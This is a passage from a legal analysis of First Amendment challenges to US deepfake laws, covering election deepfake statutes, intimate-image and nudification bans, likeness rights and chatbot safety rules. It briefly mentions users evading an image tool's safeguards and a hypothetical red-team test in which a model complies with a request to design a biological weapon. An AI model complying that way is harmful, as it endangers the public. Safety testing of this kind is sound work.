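The two sides disagreed about whether counterspeech works against political deepfakes. California's expert called the deepfakes "sticky" and said they spread too fast for governments to counteract. The challengers' expert pointed to tools that people already use to flag false posts, including X's Community Notes, in which users write corrections, and the chatbot Grok. Judge Mendez found that California had offered no substantial evidence that such methods would fail.

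That finding follows from the burden of proof, but some of the alternatives are weak substitutes. A defamation case usually outlasts a campaign, and damages cannot change the election result. Mendez did not address this problem in either order. He may have thought it did not matter, because he was sceptical of any rule that stops political speech before a court has found it unlawful.

#### The label on satire

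AB 2839 allowed satire and parody that carried a notice that the material had been manipulated. In a video, the notice had to stay up throughout, in text at least as large as any other text on the screen. On Kohls's video the notice would have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

California argued that the notice resembled the "paid for by" lines on campaign advertisements. Courts review requirements for those lines under exacting scrutiny, which means a rule must be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it, but need not be the least restrictive means. Mendez held that strict scrutiny applied because the notice altered a creative work, and that the notice was so large it would fail even a more lenient test.

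The state then proposed that the judge strike out only the size rule. He refused, because the rest of the law would have required labels on jokes but not on serious fakes. In his view, a state concerned about deception would not single out humorists. His earlier order had said that labeling requirements "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster", and the final ruling left open a broader, less obtrusive requirement.

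### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's law avoided the most obvious defect in California's. It covered fakes that risked harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters", so on paper it treated flattering and critical fakes alike. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics, challenged the law before it was next due to take effect in February 2026. O'Brien wanted to share AI images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

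Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the state's election deepfake law in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the law was not viewpoint-based on its face, but expected it to become so in practice because no candidate would sue over a fake that won votes. The state conceded that the law regulated speech by subject, which was enough to trigger strict scrutiny even without a bias against criticism.

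The law's breadth also counted against it. It covered media made with "digital technology", a phrase the statute did not define. The state's lawyer agreed that the law could reach a direct message seen by one person. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour. Hawaii argued that satire fell outside the law because no reasonable viewer would believe it, but Park noted that people had mistaken Babylon Bee articles for real news and that fact-checking sites had checked them.

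Hawaii's evidence was weak on the most important question, whether an alternative to the ban would work. Its own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot a political deepfake, and objected mainly that teaching them would cost more than a ban. Park cited the Supreme Court's rule in response that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". The legislative record also did not show that lawmakers had considered any alternative. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, describes the ruling as an important victory for satire.

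Montana's law again mainly targets criticism. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), it covers AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party and is meant to damage their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. The clause about deceiving voters might also cover flattering fakes.

The test case came from Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee, Accountability in State Government. In the 2026 primary, the committee posted flyers with AI-altered pictures of candidates. Two showed candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins, to symbolise bills they had supported. Another showed a candidate who had voted to raise the gas tax holding a pump that spilled dollar bills, with the price given as an "Arm" and a "Leg".

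The candidates' side filed complaints with the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened investigations. Monforton and Schulman (2026), writing on Bartel's behalf in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, state that the law allows civil penalties, prosecution and private suits for up to $10,000 without proof of damage. The law's satire exemption did not prevent the investigations. Just before the August hearing, the commissioner conceded that the flyers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel.

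Judge Susan Watters let the case continue despite that promise. On September 16, 2026, she held that the law was probably unconstitutional because it discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Citing *Trump v. CASA*, she protected only Bartel and his committee. They could run the advertisements they had planned for November, as *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported, but another committee with the same flyers could not rely on her order.

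The flyers also show that compulsory wording drafted in advance for every altered picture will be wrong about some of them. To use the exemption for labeled fakes, Bartel would have had to print that each picture "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". That might be fair for the candidate holding a flag, but it would be untrue of the candidate with the money-spouting pump, which nobody would mistake for a photograph.

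### What is still in force

These rulings differ in whom they protect. Hawaii's order bars the officials it names from enforcing the law and does not expressly limit that protection to the two plaintiffs, although after *CASA* the state could argue that the order should be limited to them. The California and Montana orders protect only the people who sued, so anyone else in either state who publishes a deceptive fake still risks a lawsuit, though they would have a good defence.

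California's AB 2655, which required large platforms to take down certain election deepfakes that users reported, failed for a different reason. Mendez struck it down in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). X, one of the challengers, had persuaded him that the law treated platforms as the publishers of their users' posts, which Section 230 forbids, as X's law firm Cahill (2026) explains. Section 230 is a federal statute that overrides conflicting state law, but Congress can amend it. It also does not protect the person who made the post.

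California appealed in September 2025, and the appeal appears to concern only AB 2655. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, the challengers defended the Section 230 ruling in their March 2026 brief and argued, as a fallback, that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided the case by early December 2026. If it agrees with the Section 230 ruling, it need not address the First Amendment. If it disagrees, it might write the first appellate opinion on whether an election deepfake law is constitutional, or send that question back to Mendez.

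Minnesota's law remains in effect for procedural reasons. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued in September 2024. The trial judge refused an injunction because Kohls, who labeled his videos as parody, had not shown that the law covered them, and Franson had waited too long. The Eighth Circuit agreed in February 2026. Franson's 16-month delay undercut the "sense of urgency" that a request for an injunction requires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

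California's lawyers said that a voter could mistake Kohls's Harris video for a real one, but in Minnesota the video's parody label helped defeat his standing to sue. Whether a satirist can challenge a law before anyone enforces it may therefore depend on how broadly the state interprets it.

X has also failed so far to block Minnesota's election deepfake law. The court first put X's constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case, internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports. In December 2025, the judge denied X's request for an early ruling because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. FindLaw explains that X seemed unlikely to spread deepfakes with the recklessness the law requires. None of these decisions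 found the statute constitutional. Judges hearing a better-timed challenge would be bound by the Eighth Circuit's 2014 ruling against Minnesota's older law on campaign lies.

The Babylon Bee sued New Mexico over its election deepfake law in August 2026, and no ruling in that case appears to have followed.

### The states' best argument

A state's strongest general argument is that a deepfake, unlike an ordinary lie, supplies false evidence. Readers of a leaflet accusing a candidate of corruption can ask who wrote it, but a cloned recording makes the accusation seem to come from the candidate. The candidate can deny it, but a guilty candidate would do the same, so counterspeech works less well than it did against Xavier Alvarez, whose claim anyone could check.

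The plurality in *Alvarez* gave some support to comparing election deepfake laws with impersonation laws, since it did not object to laws against impersonating government officials. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital-rights group, made this comparison in a brief supporting California's AB 2839, but conceded that AB 2839 was broader. A law modeled more closely on impersonation laws would punish only someone who knowingly passes off a fake as genuine.

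In Hawaii, the challengers' expert replied that written misinformation is also convincing, stays with people and spreads quickly. If so, a state that bans only deepfakes leaves most of the problem unaddressed, which makes its law look less necessary. To justify singling out deepfakes, a state would need studies that compare fabricated recordings with fabricated text, but the evidence in the California and Hawaii orders was mostly about the harm of deepfakes in general.

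To survive a First Amendment challenge, an election deepfake law would probably have to require proof that the speaker knew the recording was fake, that it would deceive a reasonable viewer, and that it injured the candidate, and allow only the candidate to sue. Such a law would be close to defamation law, and *Sullivan* permits it. But it would rarely help before election day. Courts are extremely reluctant to order someone to stop speaking until they have decided that the speech is unlawful, and they have almost no time to decide that when a case is filed in the last week of a campaign.

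#### Lies about how to vote

The argument is much stronger for fabricated messages about the voting process. If a recording uses a county clerk's cloned voice to announce that polling has moved to Wednesday, a judge can establish from the public record that the statement is false, without weighing anyone's politics. The recording does its damage within hours, and a voter who turns up on Wednesday can no longer vote.

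The Supreme Court has come close to approving laws against misleading voters about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), which struck down a ban on political clothing at polling places, the majority said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The remark was not necessary to the decision. Mendez also suggested a law of this kind, and the plaintiffs in Hawaii pointed out that the state already had one, which punishes people who knowingly publish false information about the time, date, place or means of voting.

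A rule against false voting information, such as the wrong election date, is content-based because officials must read the message to apply it. It is still probably the safest of the election laws discussed here, since it is narrow, its terms are factual, and a correction may come too late. It also need not mention AI, because a text message with the wrong date harms a voter as much as a cloned voice does. A state that limited the rule to synthetic media would have to justify leaving out the text message.

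In 2016, Douglass Mackey posted images falsely telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text. A federal jury convicted him of conspiring against people's right to vote, but the Second Circuit reversed in 2025 because the government had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. The court therefore did not need to settle the First Amendment question. A statute that prohibited the false message itself would not require proof of a conspiracy.

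The narrow rule would not cover most of what worries legislators, such as a fake confession of bribery. It would cover the New Hampshire call, which told people to "save" their vote for November, only to the extent that the call misled them about their right to vote in both the primary and the general election.

### Would a neutral label do better?

A legislature might drop the ban and require a label on all synthetic political media, regardless of who makes it or which side it helps. This would remove the viewpoint discrimination that Mendez and Watters found. If it had no exemptions for broadcasters or candidates, it would also remove the speaker discrimination. It would address Mendez's complaint that California's surviving labels singled out certain speakers "rather than broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled".

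The word "political" would still make the rule depend on content, much like the definition of a political sign in *Reed*. The label would also compel noncommercial speech, which in the Ninth Circuit normally means strict scrutiny. The state would have to prove that a label protects voters in a way that fact-checking cannot. It could argue that a label reaches every viewer during viewing, while a correction reaches only some of them later. But the people most intent on deceiving voters will ignore the rule, so most labels would appear on the work of people who obey the law.

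Satire is the hardest part of designing an election deepfake law. If the law exempts satire, an official has to decide what counts, which took Montana's commissioner months of investigation. If it doesn't, the label has to be unobtrusive, such as a note in the credits or a short spoken line. In 2024 Judge Mendez thought it reasonable to require a disclosure at the start and end of an audio recording and every two minutes in between. He rejected that requirement in 2025 only because it applied just to candidates' fakes of themselves.

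Removing the word "political" would make the trigger neutral on its face, but the rule would then cover holiday pictures and film trailers. If the state justified it by the danger to elections, it would burden a great deal of speech unrelated to elections. California's hidden marks are closer to neutral because they apply to AI images on any subject and don't alter what the viewer sees. But once such marks exist, a challenger can cite them as a less restrictive alternative to a visible label on political speech.

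A law requiring a small label on paid advertising by candidates and political committees, as California's AB 2355 does, has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices applied exacting scrutiny and upheld a rule that political advertisements must name who is responsible for them. An AI label would fit that tradition fairly well, because it gives voters a fact about an advertisement from a speaker who already has to disclose other facts. The fit is imperfect because voters can learn whose interests are at work from a sponsor's name but not from a production method. The rule also would not cover Kohls, The Babylon Bee or any anonymous account, so it would do little about the fakes that prompted these laws.

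## Sexual deepfakes and digital replicas

Like election deepfake laws, laws against sharing intimate images without consent depend on what a picture shows. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have nevertheless upheld intimate-image laws, two of them under strict scrutiny. Those cases involved real pictures, but legislatures have since applied the same approach to fakes, and Minnesota has gone further by penalising the software that makes them.

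### Real images

Vermont makes it a crime to disclose a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person without consent and with intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce that person. Prosecutors accused Rebekah VanBuren of posting another woman's nude photographs on Facebook and tagging her. In *Vermont v. VanBuren* (2019), the state asked the Vermont Supreme Court to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech. The court declined because the US Supreme Court had recently refused to create new categories for videos of animal cruelty, violent video games and lies about military medals.

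The court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law. It found the state's interest compelling partly because the images concern purely private matters, which the US Supreme Court protects less than speech on public issues. It also compared the law to rules against doctors disclosing patients' records and banks disclosing customers' finances. Those rules restrict speech because of its content too, and they are uncontroversial. Five features made the Vermont law narrow enough:

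- It defined the prohibited images precisely.
- The discloser had to intend harm and know that the person had not consented.
- The disclosure had to be one that would harm a reasonable person.
- Images that served the public interest fell outside the law.
- The person pictured had to have a reasonable expectation of privacy.

The last feature decided VanBuren's own case. The court upheld the law, but the prosecution failed because the woman had sent the photographs to a man she was not in a relationship with, and the state could not show that she reasonably expected him to keep them private.

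Minnesota's law did not require intent to harm, and negligence was enough for part of the offence. The Minnesota Court of Appeals struck it down for those reasons, but the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed in *State v. Casillas* (2020). It did not decide whether the law was content-based, because it thought the law passed strict scrutiny anyway. The law defined the images precisely, punished only intentional sharing without consent, and had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, scientific research and matters of public interest. The court did not consider consent a heavy requirement, since anyone who wants to share such an image can "simply ask permission".

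The Illinois Supreme Court reached the same result in *People v. Austin* (2019), by a 5–2 vote, under the less demanding test of intermediate scrutiny. Bethany Austin's fiancé was having an affair with a neighbour, whose nude photographs appeared on Austin's iPad because the couple shared an online account, according to JOLT Digest's *People v. Austin*. Austin included some of them in a letter explaining why the engagement had ended. The majority reasoned that guilt depended on how someone obtained and published an image, since publishing the same image with consent was legal.

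That reasoning resembles the Fifth Circuit's in the Texas drone case, but it is harder to accept here. The drone law applied to pictures of any person or private land. The Illinois law would not have covered private photographs of the neighbour's birthday party if Austin had attached those instead, so it depended on what the picture showed as well as how it was obtained. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, in the Cardozo Law Review, defends the Illinois approach on the ground that strict scrutiny is a poor fit for these laws. A federal court would probably call such a law content-based and then ask whether it has the safeguards that saved the laws in Vermont and Minnesota.

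### When the image is false

Most of those safeguards work equally well for fakes. A legislature can define the images, require that the person be identifiable, make lack of consent an element, and exclude matters of public concern. The harms also overlap. Megan Hurley, who testified to Minnesota legislators about fakes of herself, had never taken or exchanged a nude photograph. She missed two months of work and went into debt. An employer who finds such a picture in a search has no easy way to know that it is fake.

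The privacy reasoning applies less well to deepfakes, because a fake does not disclose a private moment. Requiring a reasonable expectation of privacy therefore makes little sense for an image generated from a holiday photograph, and the state needs another way to explain the injury.

The state could argue that a sexual deepfake is a false statement about the person it depicts. That would bring the law close to defamation, but it would also suggest a less restrictive remedy, since a caption reading "AI-generated" would correct the falsehood. The state could instead argue that putting someone's body on sexual display without permission is an injury even if every viewer knows the picture is fake. This argument explains why a label is not enough, and it matches how victims describe the harm.

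The second theory must be reconciled with *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken incest with his mother. A unanimous Supreme Court held that a public figure could not recover for emotional distress without showing a knowing or reckless falsehood. But the advertisement was a parody of a national political figure, and nobody could reasonably take it as fact. A photorealistic sexual image of a classmate has no comparable link to public debate. A ban limited to realistic images of people who have not consented, with an exception for matters of public concern, should therefore have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Fakes of politicians are the difficult cases because some will be satire.

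### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress adopted much of this design in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act creates new crimes and requires platforms to remove images.

The crimes cover knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people online, and threatening to do so. For an authentic picture of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person reasonably expected privacy. For a "digital forgery" they must show instead that the person did not consent to publication. In both cases:

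1. the person must not have voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows;
2. the image must not be a matter of public concern;
3. the publisher must intend harm or cause it.

The act covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. The act also has different intent requirements for images of minors.

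These provisions share the features that led courts to uphold the state laws, and they sensibly omit one element for forgeries, where it does not fit. A prominent label might take a realistic fake outside the definition, depending on whether a court decides that a reasonable person would view the label as part of the image.

The removal duty is more vulnerable. Since May 2026, a platform that hosts users' posts must take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that:

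- the removal provisions lack the exception for matters of public concern that limits the crimes;
- a requester needs only to state a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual;
- the act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting the request;
- a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith faces no liability, while one that keeps an unlawful image does.

A platform will therefore tend to remove anything that someone reports, just as booksellers in *Smith v. California* would have stocked fewer books out of caution. Copyright law has a similar notice system, but it makes compliance a condition of immunity rather than a duty. It also lets the poster reply and penalises people who knowingly send false notices.

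The government can answer that intimate images spread quickly and are easier to recognise than defamation. But a moderator who recognises nudity in a picture still cannot see whether the person consented. If a rival reports an adult performer's videos, she could lose her income while the platform investigates. A court might well uphold the criminal provisions and strike down the removal duty, or uphold the duty only for images that the criminal provisions also cover. No appellate court appears to have ruled on either part.

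### Synthetic images of children

The law on sexual images of children depends on whether a real child is involved. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, because making it requires the abuse of a child. Congress extended the federal ban in 1996 to images that merely "appear to be" of a minor. The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that a wholly computer-generated image records no crime and its production has no victim. The government also argued that such images might encourage abusers, but the Court found that link too indirect to justify the ban.

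*Ashcroft* left prosecutors two openings. The first concerns altered photographs of real children. The challengers had not contested the ban on these images, and the Court observed that they affect the interests of real children and so are closer to the images in *Ferber*. Several appeals courts have since upheld convictions for them. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, applied strict scrutiny and held that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the child whose face appeared and no less restrictive way to do it. *Anderson* is probably the best precedent for laws on sexual deepfakes generally, because the court accepted that a false image can injure a real person badly enough to satisfy strict scrutiny, though it is strongest when that person is a minor.

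Lawmakers can also regulate obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, whatever the age of the people depicted. In 2003 Congress passed a law against obscene depictions of minors, including drawings (section 1466A of the federal criminal code). Prosecutors do not have to prove that the child exists, but a jury must still find the image obscene, so the 2003 law does not cover every image that the 1996 law would have.

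*United States v. Anderegg* tests how far obscenity law reaches AI-generated images. In 2024, prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce obscene images of minors and sending some to a 15-year-old. In February 2025, Judge James Peterson of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge but kept the production and distribution charges. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which held that a state may not punish someone for having obscene material at home. The Supreme Court later refused to extend *Stanley* to child pornography, but it did so because of the harm to the children used in making it.

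The government appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit. The dispute is narrow because *Stanley* protects only possession in the home, not making or sending the images.

In *Ashcroft*, Justice Clarence Thomas thought the result might change if technology made it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child, because defendants could then escape conviction by claiming that genuine photographs were synthetic. Current image generators make that worry more concrete than it was in 2002. Lyons, in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), accepts that current doctrine protects synthetic material that is not obscene, but argues that the Court should reconsider. Until it does, a law is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it covers images that are obscene or show identifiable children than if it covers every image that appears to show a child.

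### From sharing images to supplying tools

The laws discussed so far all punish people who make, share or host images. Minnesota's HF 1606 regulates the tools. The governor signed it in May 2026, after only one legislator voted against it. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as the first outright ban on the technology, but notes that Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services.

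According to the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, nobody who owns or controls a website, application or other service may let a user "nudify" an image of an identifiable person, or do it for the user. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that:

1. it shows an intimate part that the original did not show;
2. a reasonable person would believe that the part belongs to the person depicted.

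The ban does not apply if the service requires the user's own technical skill. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times the actual damages. Advertising such a service is also illegal.

#### The overbreadth argument

xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits photographs on request, sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company did not defend nudified images of unwilling people. It said that its own rules already forbid them, and it has sued users who allegedly evaded its blocks, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its main argument was overbreadth.

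People who challenge a law can ordinarily assert only their own rights. The overbreadth doctrine lets them rely on the law's effect on others, so that speakers who stay silent out of fear do not have to sue. The court then weighs the law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones, as *Moody* requires. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty because it was broad enough to cover hunting videos.

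xAI made several complaints about HF 1606:

- It does not require that the person object. A user could break the rule by asking for a changed picture of herself.
- It does not require anyone to share the image.
- It does not require the company to know what happened, and it has no safe harbour for companies that police misuse.
- It has no exemption for political, artistic, medical or scientific images.
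- Its definition of intimate parts extends well beyond nudity.

HF 1606 borrows its definition of intimate parts from Minnesota's sexual assault law, which includes the groin, inner thigh and buttocks because it deals with touching. The lawyer Kathryn Tewson, quoted by Techdirt, reads HF 1606 to forbid Grok from turning a picture of her in a sundress into one of her in a bikini, even at her own request. xAI's example of an image it would forbid was a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

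The company also named narrower alternatives, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's existing law on sharing deepfakes. Its strongest authority was *Casillas*, in which Minnesota successfully defended an earlier law by pointing to its provisions on consent, intent, sharing and exemptions. The challenged law has none of these provisions.

#### The state's reply

Minnesota's fullest answer, the Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), first disputes xAI's right to sue. The state argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because its users create the pictures, and that it cannot speak for users whose conduct it forbids. This argument is fair for users who digitally undress strangers but weaker for a user who wants a bikini picture of herself. xAI told the court that it would have to restrict its image-editing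 features to avoid liability, so its interest matches hers.

The state's second argument is that HF 1606 regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. The state compares the law to the federal ban on software that breaks DVD copy protection, which appeals courts have reviewed as a rule on function. On this view, the law forbids only the automatic method of making intimate images. The images themselves remain legal, and people may still make them with a camera or, if they have the skill, with Photoshop.

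The comparison with decryption software fails because that software opens a disc whatever film is on it, while a photo editor violates HF 1606 only when the finished picture shows certain parts of a body. The same program can lawfully soften the light in the same photograph. The skill exemption is a production rule, but the statute combines it with a content rule. The state also says that the injury lies in depicting people as they did not choose to present themselves, and that injury depends on what the picture shows. Strict scrutiny therefore seems likely if a court accepts that making pictures with Grok is speech.

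Minnesota argues that the law would pass even then. It says the harm occurs when the tool makes the image, so laws against sharing act too late to prevent it. It also cites xAI's own figures against the company. In 2026 alone, xAI had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, while the alternatives said to be adequate were in force. More than half of victims do not know who made the images, so a law against users often cannot be enforced.

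This is good evidence that a state needs to regulate tools, but it does not explain why the rule must cover people who consent. The state answered that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That does not help a patient who wants to preview the result of breast surgery, and it does not explain why the legislature could not have added the words "without consent". The state has a better reply on satire, since the law covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe. But a realistic picture can still be satirical, as the Montana flyers showed.

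The table compares the features of five laws.

| Law | Consent is a defence | State of mind | Requires sharing | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Yes | Intent to harm | Yes | Public interest and public concern | Upheld, strict scrutiny |
| Minnesota, real images | Yes | Intentional sharing | Yes | Seven exemptions | Upheld, strict scrutiny |
| Illinois | Yes | Intentional sharing | Yes | Includes lawful public purpose | Upheld, intermediate scrutiny |
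| TAKE IT DOWN, forgery of an adult | Yes | Knowing publication, with harm intended or caused | Yes | Public concern | No appellate ruling |
| Minnesota, HF 1606 | No | None stated | No | Tools that need the user's skill | On hold during an appeal |

#### The refusal and the appeal

Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4 without deciding any of these arguments. The legislature had passed the law nearly three months before xAI sued. Frank wrote that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, and that its failure to do so "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply".

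The ruling followed the Eighth Circuit's decision in February that a Minnesota legislator had waited too long to challenge the state's election deepfake law. Frank called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, MPR News reported, so the ruling is not evidence that HF 1606 is constitutional. The Justice Department had supported xAI, arguing that the law went much further than its federal counterparts (Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026). The ACLU of Minnesota, which had backed an earlier version of the bill, said the final version did not strike the right balance (Techdirt, *Judge To xAI*, 2026).

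xAI appealed the same day. Frank declined to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit did suspend it. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider the likelihood of success before granting such an order, so at least two judges probably saw some merit in the challenge. But an unexplained order sets no useful precedent, and the court does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December.

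Minnesota could improve its legal position now by revising the law. A revised law could apply only where the person depicted has not consented, use a definition of nudity instead of one written for assault, and excuse companies that take reasonable steps to prevent misuse. These changes would focus the law on the harm the state described to the court, but they would still leave a new question of whether a state may hold the owner of a general-purpose tool responsible for what users do with it.

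### Voices and likenesses

Voice cloning can deprive people of work as well as dignity. In most states, people can already sue over commercial use of their name or image under the right of publicity, which can also cover imitation. In 1988, the Ninth Circuit let Bette Midler sue after Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to copy her voice in a commercial she had declined to sing in.

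Tennessee updated its right-of-publicity law in 2024 with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act. The act gives everyone a property right in their voice, including simulations that listeners can readily identify as theirs. It applies to unauthorised recordings as well as advertisements. The NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create a similar federal right over realistic digital replicas. The right would pass to heirs, and platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas when notified.

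Supporters of digital replica laws rely on *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). A television station filmed Hugo Zacchini's entire 15-second human cannonball act at an Ohio fair and showed it on the news. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the First Amendment did not prevent him from claiming damages. It reasoned that broadcasting the entire act threatened its economic value, since people who had seen it on television had less reason to pay to see it. The Court also noted that Zacchini wanted payment rather than a ban, and that the station remained free to report the event.

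*Zacchini* applies fairly well to an AI-generated album in a living singer's voice, because fans might buy it instead of her own albums. It applies less well where nothing is for sale, or where the replica says something the person never performed. The station in *Zacchini* broadcast an existing act, while a replica creates a new one that may comment on its subject. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), a soldier claimed that the film *The Hurt Locker* had used his life story. The Ninth Circuit held that California's right of publicity, as applied to the film, was a content-based restriction that failed strict scrutiny. It distinguished *Zacchini* because the film had not appropriated a performance whose value the soldier had built up.

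Likeness laws therefore depend heavily on their exceptions. The ELVIS Act protects news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment does, and NO FAKES lists similar uses. An exception that merely refers to the First Amendment cannot make the law unconstitutional, but it gives a comedian no guidance beyond the Constitution itself. A specific list gives better guidance but may omit a protected use.

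Reason's *AI Fraud Act Could Outlaw Parodies, Political Cartoons, and More* raises a further objection to a separate House proposal, the No AI FRAUD Act, which defined likenesses so broadly that it could have covered sketch comedy and political cartoons. The bill did not accept a disclaimer as a defence. It did offer a First Amendment defence, but that helps only people who can afford to litigate until a judge considers it. Speakers would have more protection if plaintiffs had to prove that a replica was neither parody nor newsworthy than if the law listed those uses as defences. Limiting liability to replicas that a reasonable listener would take for the real person would also give speakers more protection, because it would exclude most impressions.

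The ELVIS Act also covers toolmakers, but more narrowly than Minnesota's HF 1606. It applies to software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorisation. It would probably not cover a general music generator that users can prompt to imitate someone, whereas HF 1606 would make the maker of a general image editor liable for a single successful prompt.

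## Limits on what a model may say

Minnesota's nudification law holds a company responsible for what its image editor produces. Other safety rules limit what a chatbot may tell people about weapons, suicide, illness or the law. Courts have not settled whether AI output is speech, and a court that agreed with Salib that it is not protected would review most of these rules leniently. If the output is protected, the test depends mainly on what the rule requires.

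| What the rule demands | Example | Status | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output of a certain kind | Michigan's SB 760, on chatbots that minors use | Bill | Strict scrutiny |
| Safeguards against dangerous capabilities | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Disputed: intermediate or strict |
| Design duties for chatbots that minors use | California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Varies by duty |
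| No professional advice | New York's S7263 | Bill | Strict, unless a court treats it as a licensing rule |
| Payment or changes after harm | Florida's suit against OpenAI | Pending in state court | Varies by claim |

A ban on a kind of output is the easiest rule to classify as content-based. Michigan's SB 760 would keep minors away from chatbots "foreseeably capable" of, for example, encouraging illegal activity or prioritizing agreement with the user's beliefs. Applying that rule requires judging what the chatbot's words mean. Barthold is open to the idea that a ban on chatbots talking minors into suicide could survive strict scrutiny. He doubts that a ban on chatbots agreeing too much with a teenager's opinions could, and he asks why a chatbot should not help a minor weigh the case for civil disobedience.

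### Safeguards against mass-casualty weapons

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required them to assess whether a model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks but does not forbid them to release a model. The constitutional argument over SB 1047 therefore never reached a court, though any similar law would raise it again.

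#### The argument from function

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that SB 1047, then pending, regulated models for what they do and not for what they express. Limiting the release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, suppresses no message, because no human wrote the weights and even experts can barely interpret them. Like Salib, the article treats the output as a tool for expression, so a limit on output should face intermediate scrutiny at most.

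The paper tests this on a hard case in which regulators have safety experts try to get a model to design a biological weapon, and the model complies. The developer would then have to add controls that worked or shelve the model. The paper argues that this would be lawful, just as a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. It accepts that a state could not deliberately set impossible standards or forbid models to criticise the government.

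The argument relies on three cases about computer code, which opponents of SB 1047 cited too:

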